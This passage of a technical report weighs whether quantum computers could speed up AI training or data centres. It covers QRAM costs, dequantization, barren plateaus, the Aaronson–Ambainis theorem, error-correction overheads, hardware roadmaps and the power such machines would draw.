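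Quantum computers could also exchange qubits over fibre. Spiropulu and Neven suggest such links could ease the bottleneck when a model trains across distant data centres. They rely on *Exponential Quantum Communication Advantage in Distributed Inference and Learning* (Gilboa, Michaeli and colleagues, 2023), which considers a model whose layers alternate between two sites. If the input has *N* numbers, ordinary links must carry at least about √*N* bits to estimate the model's loss or gradients. Quantum links need a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log *N*, as long as the model has few layers and the sites accept a fixed error.

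This advantage doesn't depend on how the data was loaded, but it applies only to models built from quantum operations. Gilboa and colleagues showed that such models can approximate certain networks for analysing graphs and score about as well as standard models on common tests. They also proved that linear classification gets no exponential saving in communication.

The practical benefit for linked data centres looks small. For an input of a trillion numbers, the proof shows only that ordinary links must carry at least about a million bits, which a pair of fibres can send in well under a microsecond. Real training sends far more, but developers can buy more fibre. The quantum method still needs messages to go back and forth about once per layer, and each takes as long to arrive as an ordinary signal.

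### Training neural networks

Spiropulu and Neven describe a more ambitious proposal, by Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd, for training certain wide and deep networks. If a network has *n* weights and learns from about *n* examples, classical training takes about *t* × *n*² steps to go through the examples *t* times. The quantum algorithm would take *n* + *t* × log *n*. For a trillion examples and ten passes, classical training would take about 10²⁵ steps and the quantum algorithm about 10¹². But the quantum algorithm requires a QRAM that holds all the training data, and Spiropulu and Neven call a large QRAM "aspirational".

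Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2024), proposed a method that doesn't need QRAM. HHL solves only linear equations, but each training step depends non-linearly on the current weights. Liu and colleagues therefore treat products of weights as extra unknowns. If a rule for updating a weight *u* involves *u*², they add *u*² as a separate variable with its own rule, which may involve *u*³, and so on. This turns the training steps into a very long list of linear equations. They cut the list off at some point and use a version of HHL to solve all *T* steps together, in a time that grows with *T*² and a power of log *n*.

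The method works only under three conditions:

- The network must be sparse, with most of its weights set to zero, so that loading and reading it doesn't take too long.
- The training must be mostly "dissipative", meaning that small errors shrink from step to step. Otherwise, the error from cutting off the list grows exponentially.
- Each adjustment must be small.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary computers to test whether real training meets the second condition. They trained an image classifier with 7 million parameters in the usual way, then kept only the largest 10% of its weights. In further training, their estimate of the error fell at first and then began to grow exponentially. They therefore propose reading out the weights every 100 steps and loading them again, which resets the error but temporarily lowers accuracy. For a network with 103 million parameters, they checked only the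 starting point, which looked favourable.

Liu and colleagues expect language models to behave like their image classifiers, but didn't test one. Even if larger models do behave the same way, the method leaves the expensive first stage of training to ordinary chips, and reading the weights out would be slow. A tenth of a trillion weights is 100 billion numbers, and the number of measurements grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many measurements. Liu and colleagues don't claim to beat every possible classical method, and they note that a complicated network's update rule may be too hard to write in the form their algorithm needs.

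### Better materials

Quantum computers could also help indirectly, by simulating matter. Because electrons obey quantum mechanics, an exact description of those in a molecule or solid can require a list of numbers that doubles in length with each electron added. A quantum computer can represent the same state with a number of qubits roughly proportional to the system's size. Spiropulu and Neven compare a quantum computer to a laboratory that a scientist can program, and suggest using its results to train ordinary AI models of chemistry, which are only as accurate as their training data.

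One of Spiropulu and Neven's examples is the fuel in a fusion reactor. Designers need to know how quickly hot, dense plasma slows down a fast particle, but this is hard to measure because the conditions are like those in Jupiter's core and an experiment lasts a few billionths of a second at most. A quantum simulation could supply these figures. Spiropulu and Neven also hope for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could carry electricity to a large site with almost no loss. Similar calculations might help engineers find materials for transistors that switch at lower voltages.

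Simulating molecules and materials suits quantum computers much better than processing large datasets does. A molecule takes little data to describe, the answer may be a single number, and the difficult part of the calculation is itself quantum mechanical. But the effect on data centres would be slow and uncertain. A simulation can identify a promising material, but engineers still have to make it, test it and build factories for it. Simulations would not shorten the current wait for electrical transformers and gas turbines.

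## The view that quantum computers would not help with deep learning

A quantum algorithm can need far fewer steps than an ordinary one and still finish later, because a quantum computer takes longer over each step. It also costs much more to run. In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) surveyed the quantum algorithms that might speed up deep learning (the training and running of neural networks with many layers) and weighed the steps saved against the slower speed and higher cost. They conclude that, without a breakthrough, quantum computers won't have a meaningful effect on deep learning in the next decade or two.

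### The overhead

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for the same money and time, an ordinary machine performs about 10¹³ times as many operations as a superconducting quantum computer, whose qubits are tiny circuits cooled to near absolute zero. Superconducting quantum computers run at about 2 million operations a second, roughly a thousandth of the clock rate of an ordinary chip. Error correction slows them by another factor of 100, to 20,000 operations a second.

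The remaining factor of 10⁸ comes from how much parallel computing a dollar buys. IBM charged $1.60 a second for a 27-qubit machine, which is assumed to do about ten operations at a time, so a dollar buys roughly 10⁵ error-corrected operations. An H100 rents for $2 to $4 an hour, so a dollar buys one second on about 1,200 of them, which together perform more than 10¹⁸ FLOP.

This rough figure could be too high or too low. Counting a quantum gate as equal to a FLOP makes the quantum computer look better than it is, because one FLOP takes hundreds of logic gates. Using the IBM price has the same effect, because 27 physical qubits are too few to make even one good logical qubit. But rental prices for scarce experimental machines could fall a long way.

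With this overhead, a quantum search that needs √*x* steps instead of *x* breaks even when

10¹³ × √*x* = *x*

which gives √*x* = 10¹³ and *x* = 10²⁶. The quantum computer would then have to take 10¹³ steps one after another, and at 20,000 a second that takes 16 years. Gundlach and colleagues allow a month for such a calculation. In a month the machine could search about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, a job that ordinary chips would do more cheaply.

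The same calculation gives very different results for other speed-ups, ignoring constant factors:

| Quantum speed-up | Ordinary steps at break-even | Quantum steps | Time at 20,000 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* to √*x*, as in Grover's search | 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 16 years |
| *N*³ to *N*², as in matrix multiplication | 10³⁹ | 10²⁶ | 160 trillion years |
| *x* to the fourth root of *x* | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 22,000 | 1 second |
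| *x* to log₂ *x* | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 49 | 2 milliseconds |

So the overhead rules out small speed-ups but not large ones. Most of the algorithms with large speed-ups need a QRAM, which is a separate problem. The last two rows count a QRAM look-up as a single fast step.

### What this means for each part of deep learning

Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices. For two dense *N* × *N* matrices, the usual method takes about *N*³ steps, and a quantum method takes about *N*²/*ε*, where *ε* is the permitted error. For a model with *N* = 16,384, the quantum method saves at most a factor of 16,384. Even with that saving, the overhead of 10¹³ means the usual method would be about 600 million times as efficient.

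The survey also mentions faster classical methods, the best of which took about *N* to the power of 2.37, and says that most researchers expected to get close to *N*² eventually. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI ruled this out in November 2026 by proving that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. The quantum method therefore keeps a theoretical lead of *N* to the power of ¼ over any classical one, but this makes no practical difference because it would overcome the overhead only for matrices with 10⁵² numbers on a side.

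Attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each token with the others, takes about *N*² comparisons for a text of *N* tokens. If only *k* other tokens matter to each token, a quantum algorithm can reduce the work by a factor of about √(*N*/*k*). For a million tokens and *k* = 100, the reduction is 100-fold.

Developers could also use Grover's algorithm to search for good hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training starts. Gundlach and colleagues find that this would be worthwhile only for searches of about 10²⁴ settings or more. This threshold is lower than 10²⁶, presumably because their model includes hardware improvements over time. The largest search they know of used several hundred training runs. Each check would be a complete training run, which the quantum computer would have to carry out in superposition. Training also normally involves some randomness, and Grover's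 algorithm tends to fail if the same check can give different answers.

In reinforcement learning, a quantum computer could search for the best action, but it would have an advantage only when there are more than 10²⁰ possible actions, far more than the perhaps 200,000 tokens a language model chooses from at each step.

Clustering looks more promising. Developers group similar pieces of training data to remove duplicates and pick the most useful examples. Ordinary clustering takes time proportional to the number of examples, *n*, while a quantum version takes time that grows only with log *n*, if the data falls into clear groups and sits in a QRAM. Gundlach and colleagues point out that language models already train on about 10¹³ tokens, and Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would use 2 × 10¹⁵, which would be past the break-even point in the table if each token counted as one example. But developers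 cluster whole documents, and at 1,000 tokens per document, even that run would have too few examples to break even.

### Getting a model in and out

A model with 1 trillion parameters of 4 bits each contains 4 × 10¹² bits. If 40 qubits held the model, each measurement would yield at most 40 bits, so an operator would have to prepare and measure the qubits at least 10¹¹ times to read out the whole model. If each run took a millisecond, which is long enough for only 20 error-corrected operations, this would take three years. Two Rubin chips can read the same parameters from their memory in 13 milliseconds.

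Loading a model's parameters into a quantum computer is just as slow. At 20,000 operations a second, loading a trillion parameters one by one takes about a year and a half. Measurement destroys the quantum state, so the operator would have to load everything again for the next run unless a quantum random-access memory (QRAM) held the data.

One way to avoid the readout problem is to keep the trained network inside the quantum computer and read out only its answers, as Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd's method for wide and deep networks does. Gundlach and colleagues note that this method never produces weights an ordinary chip could use, so every later answer would need the quantum computer too.

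### The cost of QRAM

Ordinary memory can send a request to one address without involving the others. A QRAM has to respond to a superposition of all the addresses, so every look-up involves every cell. In the best-known design, the bucket brigade, the address travels down a tree of switches. The first bit sets the top switch to left or right, the second bit passes through that switch and sets one on the next level, and so on. A memory with *N* cells has *N* − 1 switches, and a request in superposition uses all of them.

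In *QRAM*, Jaques and Rattew (2023) divide proposals for this kind of memory into active and passive ones. An active QRAM needs external equipment to drive its switches with control pulses or correct their errors, so it needs ordinary electronics in proportion to its size. Their main argument is about what else those electronics could do.

Suppose a QRAM holds a matrix with a million rows and a million columns. It would need roughly a trillion small processors to manage its trillion entries. Those processors could multiply the matrix by a list of numbers. Each would do one multiplication, and they could then add the results in pairs, which takes 20 rounds for a row of a million. A single QRAM look-up passes through 40 levels of switches, so it takes about as long as the whole multiplication.

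Many quantum algorithms for linear algebra amount to applying a polynomial of degree *k* to a matrix. Jaques and Rattew prove that this takes at least about *k* look-ups in general, while the processors need about *k* multiplications for the same job. The quantum advantage therefore disappears, even for problems where no clever classical algorithm is known. They find one possible exception, for sparse matrices on machines large enough that wiring limits the processors but small enough that signal delay doesn't matter. There the quantum computer could be faster by a factor of up to the square root of the number of non-zero entries.

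A passive QRAM would avoid this argument, because a request would travel through it without any outside help. But then nothing corrects errors along the way. If each part fails with probability *p*, a bucket-brigade look-up fails with a probability of about

*p* × (log₂ *N*)²

For a trillion cells this is 1,600 × *p*. At today's typical error rate of one in a thousand, nearly every look-up would fail. An error rate of one in a million would cut failures to 0.16% of look-ups. Engineers would also have to connect this unprotected memory to an error-corrected computer without ruining the quantum state.

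Jaques and Rattew's energy example is less convincing. They assume that each look-up loses one photon of visible light per bit, and estimate the loss at about 1 kilojoule for 2⁵⁰ bits. But a visible photon carries about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the loss would be less than half a millijoule. That is still about ten million times the energy needed to read one byte from ordinary memory.

The conclusion also depends on how much power and computing each memory cell needs. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (2025) accepts that an error-corrected QRAM must be active, but points out that ordinary DRAM is active too and usually draws less power than the processor it serves. A QRAM that used similarly little power would be "practically passive". *From Bits to Qubits* (2026), a review of ways to load data, separates the quantum resources a look-up needs from the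 ordinary computing that supports it, and suggests more research on designs in which only the ordinary computing grows with the size of the memory. Jaques and Rattew themselves do not rule out noisy passive memories. Language models still work when engineers round their weights to as few as 2 bits, so they might also tolerate errors in looking those weights up.

### Dequantization

Dequantization means removing a quantum speed-up by finding a classical algorithm that uses the same approach. The best-known case is Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum algorithm for recommendation systems. In January 2018, *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* described it as a significant speed-up for a real application, but cautioned that no convincing argument ruled out a comparably fast classical algorithm. That July, Tang's *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* presented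 one.

The quantum algorithm stores a user's preferences as amplitudes. If a user rates two films 3 and 4, measuring the state picks the first with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. An ordinary computer can make the same random choice if it stores the squared ratings at the bottom of a tree in which each higher node holds the sum of the two nodes below it. It starts at the top, where the sum is 25, and at each branch goes left or right with probability proportional to the sum on each side. With a million films, this takes 20 steps.

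Kerenidis and Prakash had assumed that their data was already in a structure like this. Tang gave the classical computer the same structure and used samples of this kind to find the few patterns that explain most people's tastes. The classical algorithm is only polynomially slower than the quantum one, so the exponential speed-up had come from the way the data was stored.

Dequantization doesn't work everywhere. *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) tested such algorithms on film recommendations and investment portfolios. The algorithms performed well only on very large matrices with a low condition number and low rank, meaning that a few patterns account for nearly all the data. Real datasets are often sparse and have high rank. Even where dequantization works, the classical algorithm can need many more steps than the quantum one. For a polynomial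 of degree *k*, Jaques and Rattew give about *k* look-ups for the quantum algorithm and *k*⁹ steps for a leading classical one. If look-ups took no more resources than other quantum operations, this gap would exceed the overhead of 10¹³ once *k* passed about 42. Dequantization alone is therefore a weaker objection than the resources QRAM requires.

### Barren plateaus

Developers could train quantum neural networks instead of using quantum computers to speed up ordinary ones. A quantum neural network is a quantum circuit with adjustable gates. An ordinary computer estimates the loss from repeated measurements of the circuit, changes the gate settings slightly and repeats the process. These networks need no QRAM if the circuit encodes the data, and small ones run on existing quantum computers.

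Variational quantum circuits can be very hard to train because of barren plateaus. *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (Larocca, Thanasilp et al., 2024) describes these as regions where the loss is almost flat, and becomes exponentially flatter as the circuit gets more qubits. The variance of the loss over different parameter settings shrinks at least as fast as 1/*b*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of qubits and *b* is greater than 1.

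If *b* is 2, a typical change in the loss is about 1/√(2ⁿ). Averaging *M* measurements leaves a random error of about 1/√*M*, so it takes roughly 2ⁿ measurements to tell which direction lowers the loss. At a million measurements a second, this takes one second for 20 qubits, 36 years for 50, and 4 × 10¹⁶ years for 100. With fewer measurements, the training software would follow random noise.

A flexible circuit of n qubits can move its state in any of 2ⁿ directions, and a small adjustment is unlikely to affect the particular quantity that the operator measures. The huge space of states that made quantum networks attractive therefore also makes them hard to train. A poor choice of starting state or measurement, or noise in the hardware, can cause the same problem. Designers can avoid it with more restricted circuits, but Larocca and colleagues discuss a connection between circuits without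 plateaus and circuits that ordinary computers can simulate, which have little need for quantum hardware.

Ordinary deep networks can have vanishing gradients too, but an ordinary chip can compute a very small gradient directly, whereas a quantum computer has to estimate it from repeated measurements. *Variational quantum computing for quantum simulation* (2025) says that many consider barren plateaus, regions where the gradients nearly vanish, the most serious obstacle to larger quantum networks. Benchmarks cited by Gundlach and colleagues also found that quantum models had little or no advantage over ordinary ones. But those tests were necessarily small, and researchers developed much of ordinary deep learning by experimenting on machines big enough to show what worked.

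### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

The largest quantum speed-ups depend on a pattern in the input. Shor's factoring algorithm, for example, finds how often a sequence repeats. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture that would rule out exponential savings on certain questions when the input has no such pattern. In November 2026, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, from the startup Physical Superintelligence, announced a proof. The company's research system had found it on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model.

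The theorem covers polynomials whose variables are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. If the polynomial has degree *d* and variance *v*, the theorem guarantees that some bit has influence at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many bits there are.

This matters for quantum computers because of a result from 1998. If a quantum computer looks at its input *T* times before answering yes or no, its probability of saying yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. An ordinary computer can therefore predict the answer by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the polynomial hardly varies. Physical Superintelligence gives this example:

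*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The fourth bit has an influence of 0.25, and no other bit has more than 0.02. Before the computer reads any bits, *f* is known only to be between 0.1 and 0.9. If the fourth bit is 0, *f* is at most 0.4, and if it is 1, *f* is at least 0.6, so reading that bit is enough to tell whether yes or no is more likely.

On most inputs, an ordinary computer can therefore match a quantum computer that looks at the input *T* times by looking at most a fixed power of *T* times. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain the proof in a form other specialists can follow, and the program Lean has checked every step.

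The theorem still allows polynomial speed-ups such as Grover's, and it doesn't cover the rare inputs that do have a pattern. In the blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson rejects the claim that the proof ends the dream of quantum supremacy. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm or the simulation of molecules. It also covers only yes-or-no questions, and Yamakawa and Zhandry showed in 2022 that exponential speed-ups are possible on random inputs when the task is to find a solution.

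For deep learning, the theorem mainly implies that superposition alone would not give an exponential advantage on arbitrary large datasets. Text and images are far from random, so they might contain patterns that a quantum computer could exploit, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Objections that oracle sketching avoids

Quantum oracle sketching, the method in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, needs neither a QRAM nor a full readout of the weights. It also doesn't search for good circuit settings by trial and error, so barren plateaus don't arise.

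Dequantization can't remove the advantage either, because the proof sets a lower bound on the memory any classical algorithm needs to solve the task in general. The advantage might also extend to recommendation systems, where Tang's algorithm saves time but still needs a large stored table. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem doesn't rule out the advantage, because the proof of the advantage uses inputs with a hidden relationship that random data almost never has.

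The overhead remains, however, because oracle sketching saves memory, not steps. If each sample took 1,000 gates, as in Markidis's test, a quantum computer running 20,000 operations a second would process 20 samples a second and need a year and a half for a billion. An ordinary computer could store a billion numbers in 4 gigabytes and process them in seconds. The memory saving would be worth the wait only for data too large to store at a reasonable price, but a slow quantum computer would have the most trouble processing that much data.

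### Assumptions that could change

Price is the least certain part of the overhead. If quantum computing became 10,000 times cheaper relative to ordinary chips, the overhead would fall to 10⁹ and a Grover search would break even at 10¹⁸ possibilities. That search would take 10⁹ steps, or about 14 hours. This is feasible, but it would help only if deep learning had a problem that required such a large blind search. Matrix multiplication would break even for matrices with a billion rows and columns, and one multiplication at the same speed would take more than a million years.

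Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar test, multiplying the running times by factors from 0.001 to 10,000. Dense matrix multiplication almost always stayed out of reach beyond 2050. Faster gates would help most, because many of these algorithms are limited more by running time than by the number of qubits. Renting a neutral-atom machine costs about a tenth as much as renting a superconducting one, but its gates are about ten times slower. Light-based machines could be faster, though there isn't enough data to judge them. Progress in GPUs might also stall in the 2030s, which would let quantum computers catch up.

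### New algorithms

The survey covers only algorithms published by 2025, and it assumes that their running times won't improve. AI systems now solve open problems in this field every few weeks, and Aaronson expects them to find surprising new algorithms and prove that others can't exist. A survey of known algorithms is therefore weaker evidence about the 2030s than it would have been a few years ago.

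But AI can improve classical algorithms too. OpenAI has found a way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, with fewer operations than the standard method from the 1960s. Some of the new proofs, such as that of the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, rule out quantum speed-ups that people had hoped for. Others show that a quantum advantage remains, such as the proof by Chakrabarti and colleagues that classical algorithms can't close the fourth-power gap for dense matrices.

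Some of the obstacles apply to any algorithm, including those not yet discovered. No algorithm can extract a trillion arbitrary parameters from one measurement of 40 qubits, or search much faster than Grover's algorithm without using some structure in the problem. A discovery that overturned the survey's conclusion would probably have to give more than a quadratic speed-up on a learning problem with a short input and a short answer, or on one whose data a simple formula can generate. Training a language model on trillions of tokens of text doesn't fit either description.

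## Could quantum machines be built at the size and speed required?

A quantum computer in late 2026 can do a few hundred to a few thousand operations before an error is likely to spoil the result. Useful calculations would take hundreds of millions or more.

### What today's machines can do

In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran random circuits of increasing size on four machines and recorded the largest that still worked. They left out circuits with very few qubits or steps, because ordinary computers can simulate those easily.

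| Machine | Physical qubits | Qubits in the largest circuit | Operations in that circuit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105, superconducting | 6 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156, superconducting | 6 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2 | 56 trapped ions | 12 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 trapped ions | 16 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error correction | the same 98 ions | 4 logical | 40 | 4.9 |

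Superconducting qubits are fast, but they are fixed in place on a chip and interact only with their neighbours. Making two distant qubits interact takes extra steps, each of which can introduce an error. Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine, Helios, can move its ions so that any two can interact, but Google's superconducting chip, Willow, is about 66,000 times as fast.

Neutral atoms, which physicists hold in place with laser beams, are also slower than superconducting circuits but easier to collect in large numbers. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a Caltech group has handled 6,100 at once, a record for controlling atoms but not for computing with them. A Harvard group ran algorithms on 280 atoms in 2023. Photonic machines, whose qubits are particles of light, have been much smaller. Aurora, which the Canadian company Xanadu described in 2025, had 12 qubits.

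The usual benchmark for a useful quantum computer is breaking RSA-2048, an encryption standard that relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a 617-digit number. This task has nothing to do with AI, but researchers have worked out its requirements in unusual detail. Proctor and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take a circuit of about 250 million operations on their scale, 166,000 times as many as Helios managed. Calculating an energy level of FeMoco, a molecule that is hard to simulate, would take 340 million.

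Better qubits alone probably won't close that gap. Without error correction, a machine with error rate *ε* can run at most about 1/(2*ε*) operations, so Helios has an effective error rate of about 0.03%. Quantinuum's machines have doubled their scores about every 1.4 years, and IBM's about every 2.1 years. Even if this continued, the two companies wouldn't reach the target until sometime between 2050 and 2070.

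### From physical to logical qubits

In the surface code, the best-studied form of error correction for superconducting chips, a logical qubit is a square patch of *d* × *d* physical qubits. Another *d*² − 1 qubits sit between them and compare their neighbours about once a microsecond. An ordinary computer, the decoder, uses these comparisons to work out which errors probably occurred. It goes wrong only when errors line up across at least half the patch, which takes at least (*d* + 1)/2 of them. A common approximation for the chance of failure per cycle is

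*P* ≈ 0.1 × (*p* / 0.01)^((*d* + 1)/2)

where *p* is the physical error rate. If *p* is above the threshold of about 1%, a larger patch makes matters worse. If *p* is 0.1%, each increase of two in *d* makes failure ten times rarer.

The newest estimate for RSA-2048 shows how large the patches must be. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, describe a circuit with 1,450 logical qubits that needs about nine runs of 328 million Toffoli gates each. The whole job takes 2.66 days, so one run takes about seven hours, or 25 billion cycles. With 1,450 logical qubits, there are 3.7 × 10¹³ chances to fail per run. If each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, about 4% of runs fail, which is acceptable. The formula then gives the patch size:

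| Physical error rate | *d* | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Total for 1,450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 53 | 5,600 | 8.1 million |
| 0.1% | 27 | 1,460 | 2.1 million |
| 0.01% | 13 | 340 | 490,000 |

Sharma and Lau assume an error rate of 0.1% but arrive at only 997,192 physical qubits, or about 690 per logical qubit. Their layout follows an earlier design that packs idle logical qubits more tightly.

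Actual chips have done worse than the middle row. In 2024 Google made one logical qubit from 101 of Willow's physical qubits. It failed in 0.143% of cycles, and each increase of two in *d* cut failures by a factor of 2.14, not ten. At that rate, reaching a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per cycle would take a patch with *d* = 81, or about 13,000 physical qubits, and the whole machine would need 19 million.

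### The logical qubits built so far

Companies use the term "logical qubit" for very different things. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, explains that the code it used only detects errors, so the operator has to discard any run with an error. If each step had a 1% chance of error, only one run in 23,000 would complete 1,000 steps without one.

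In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced a 15-minute computation on 70 encoded qubits, with 2,415 two-qubit gates. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports that the encoding reduced errors to about a tenth of the physical rate. According to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026), researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities of all the machine's samples on ordinary computers, which took little computation because the 70 qubits lay in a line. This refutes Rojas's report that no supercomputer could check the answer in a reasonable time. The run is still evidence that encoding helps, but it gives little reason to think the machine outperformed ordinary computers.

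Quantinuum's logical qubits are fewer but do correct errors. In the benchmark by Proctor and colleagues, they handled far smaller circuits than Helios's bare ions, because the simple code's extra operations introduced more errors than it corrected. Later results are better. Quantinuum has reported a code that stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones (Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). In a separate test, decoding cut the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. At the lower rate, about half of all 100-layer runs would contain an error.

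Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase have also run small versions of HHL, the algorithm for linear equations, and of an optimisation algorithm. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that the largest run used 12 logical qubits on 97 physical ones and that the researchers don't consider the whole computation fault-tolerant.

Helios's lowest failure rate is 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, which Hughes (2026) describes as a record in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. If every Toffoli gate failed that often, a single RSA-2048 run would still contain about 1,600 errors. Rojas quotes the physicist Robin Blume-Kohout as saying that a scaled-up version could be reliable enough with "less than a million physical qubits". Rojas presents Blume-Kohout as an outside voice, but he co-wrote the benchmark study with many Quantinuum researchers.

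### Designs with fewer qubits

Estimates of the physical qubits needed to factor RSA-2048 have fallen quickly, from about a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) brought the number below one million. As *4,099 Qubits* points out, only this last step kept the hardware assumptions the same. The estimates from 2026 are lower still, but they assume different machines.

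*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) replaces the surface code with denser codes that store many logical qubits in one block. These codes need connections between distant qubits, and *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that nobody has demonstrated such connections in superconducting chips. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a superconducting qubit that rarely flips between 0 and 1, so the code mainly has to correct the other kind of error. The start-up Oratomic has the smallest estimate, about 10,000 neutral atoms, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

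| Design | Physical qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 | Hardest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface code | 997,192 | 2.7 days | A million good qubits |
| Surface code, larger machine | 3.2 million | 16 hours | Three million good qubits |
| Pinnacle | under 100,000 | one month | Long-range connections |
| Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.1 days | A bit flip about once a century per qubit |
| Compact neutral-atom designs | from about 10,000 | 25 to 110 years | Decades of operation |

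The cat-qubit requirement is far beyond anything measured. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need around 45,000 qubits if a bit flipped about once an hour instead. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that the surface-code figures also assume a chip with no defective qubits.

A machine with slower qubits needs more of them to produce an answer quickly. With one million qubits and a cycle of one microsecond, the Pinnacle design takes eight hours. Trapped ions typically need a millisecond per cycle, and although they make fewer errors, a million of them would take nearly three months.

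### How the speed compares with an accelerator's

A future machine with 10,000 logical qubits, each performing one operation per microsecond, would perform 10¹⁰ operations per second. A single Rubin chip performs 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second, 1.75 million times as many.

One operation per microsecond is also very optimistic. Sharma and Lau's machine would perform 13,000 Toffoli gates a second, or nine per logical qubit. A surface-code gate usually takes many cycles, some gates must wait for the decoder, and at any moment most of the logical qubits are only storing data. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes over 100 Toffoli gates, so the million-qubit machine could do that about 100 times a second. The Rubin chip does it nearly 9 × 10¹⁵ times a second. That gap is larger than the 10¹³ overhead that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for equal spending,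 even though the quantum machine would cost far more than one chip.

But a quantum gate isn't equivalent to a classical operation, because it acts on a whole superposition at once. Three billion Toffoli gates are enough to break RSA-2048, while the best known classical method needs roughly 2¹¹² steps (5 × 10³³).

### Promised dates

IBM's record on its roadmap is mixed. It delivered a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023, as planned, and then turned to smaller chips with fewer errors. In 2022 it promised a system with more than 4,000 qubits for 2025, but it didn't build one. IBM now plans to exceed 1,000 qubits in 2027 by linking two of its next Nighthawk processors (IBM, 2026). The target for each processor is 520 qubits and 10,000 accurate operations (Gibson, 2026, *IBM's Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality*). The previous plan was to link nine smaller processors (Holwerda, 2026, *IBM to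 offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*). The total number of qubits stays the same, but IBM will learn less about linking many chips.

IBM's larger goal is to build Starling, a machine with about 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million operations, by 2029, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. If IBM meets this target, Starling will have about a seventh of the logical qubits in Sharma and Lau's circuit and could perform at most a third of the operations in one run. It would have more than enough qubits for the classification task that Zhao and colleagues calculated would take 60.

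Google said in 2021 that it wanted a useful error-corrected machine with a million physical qubits by 2029. Its Willow chip has 105, so Google would need nearly 10,000 times as many within about three years.

### Power

Superconducting qubits work at about 0.02 degrees above absolute zero. Moving heat *Q* from a cold temperature *T*c to a warm one *T*h takes work of at least

*W* = *Q* × (*T*h − *T*c) / *T*c

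Removing a watt of heat from a stage at 0.02 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 15,000 watts of electricity, and real refrigerators need much more. Engineers therefore keep most of the electronics outside the coldest stage.

The total for a million-qubit machine depends on designs that don't exist yet, but round assumptions give an idea of the scale:

| Part | Assumption | Power |
|---|---|---|
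| Cooling | 25 kilowatts per refrigerator, 1,000 qubits in each | 25 megawatts |
| Control electronics | 10 watts per physical qubit | 10 megawatts |
| Decoding | One Rubin chip per logical qubit, at 2.5 kilowatts | 3.6 megawatts |

That comes to about 39 megawatts, a small fraction of what Colossus 2 can draw. Larger refrigerators or more efficient electronics could reduce the power needed a good deal. Machines that use ions or neutral atoms don't need such extreme cold, but they need lasers and take longer to run a computation.

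A quantum computer that draws 39 megawatts and runs 13,000 Toffoli gates a second uses about 3,000 joules per gate. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt site would use 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, so the quantum computer saves energy only if each Toffoli gate replaces more than about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Breaking RSA-2048 would meet this condition. It would take about 2.5 gigawatt-hours, enough energy for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on accelerators, and the classical method needs hundreds of millions of times more FLOP than that. Matrix multiplication does not meet the condition, so the energy saving that Spiropulu and Neven hope for would not extend to the main computation in training a language model.

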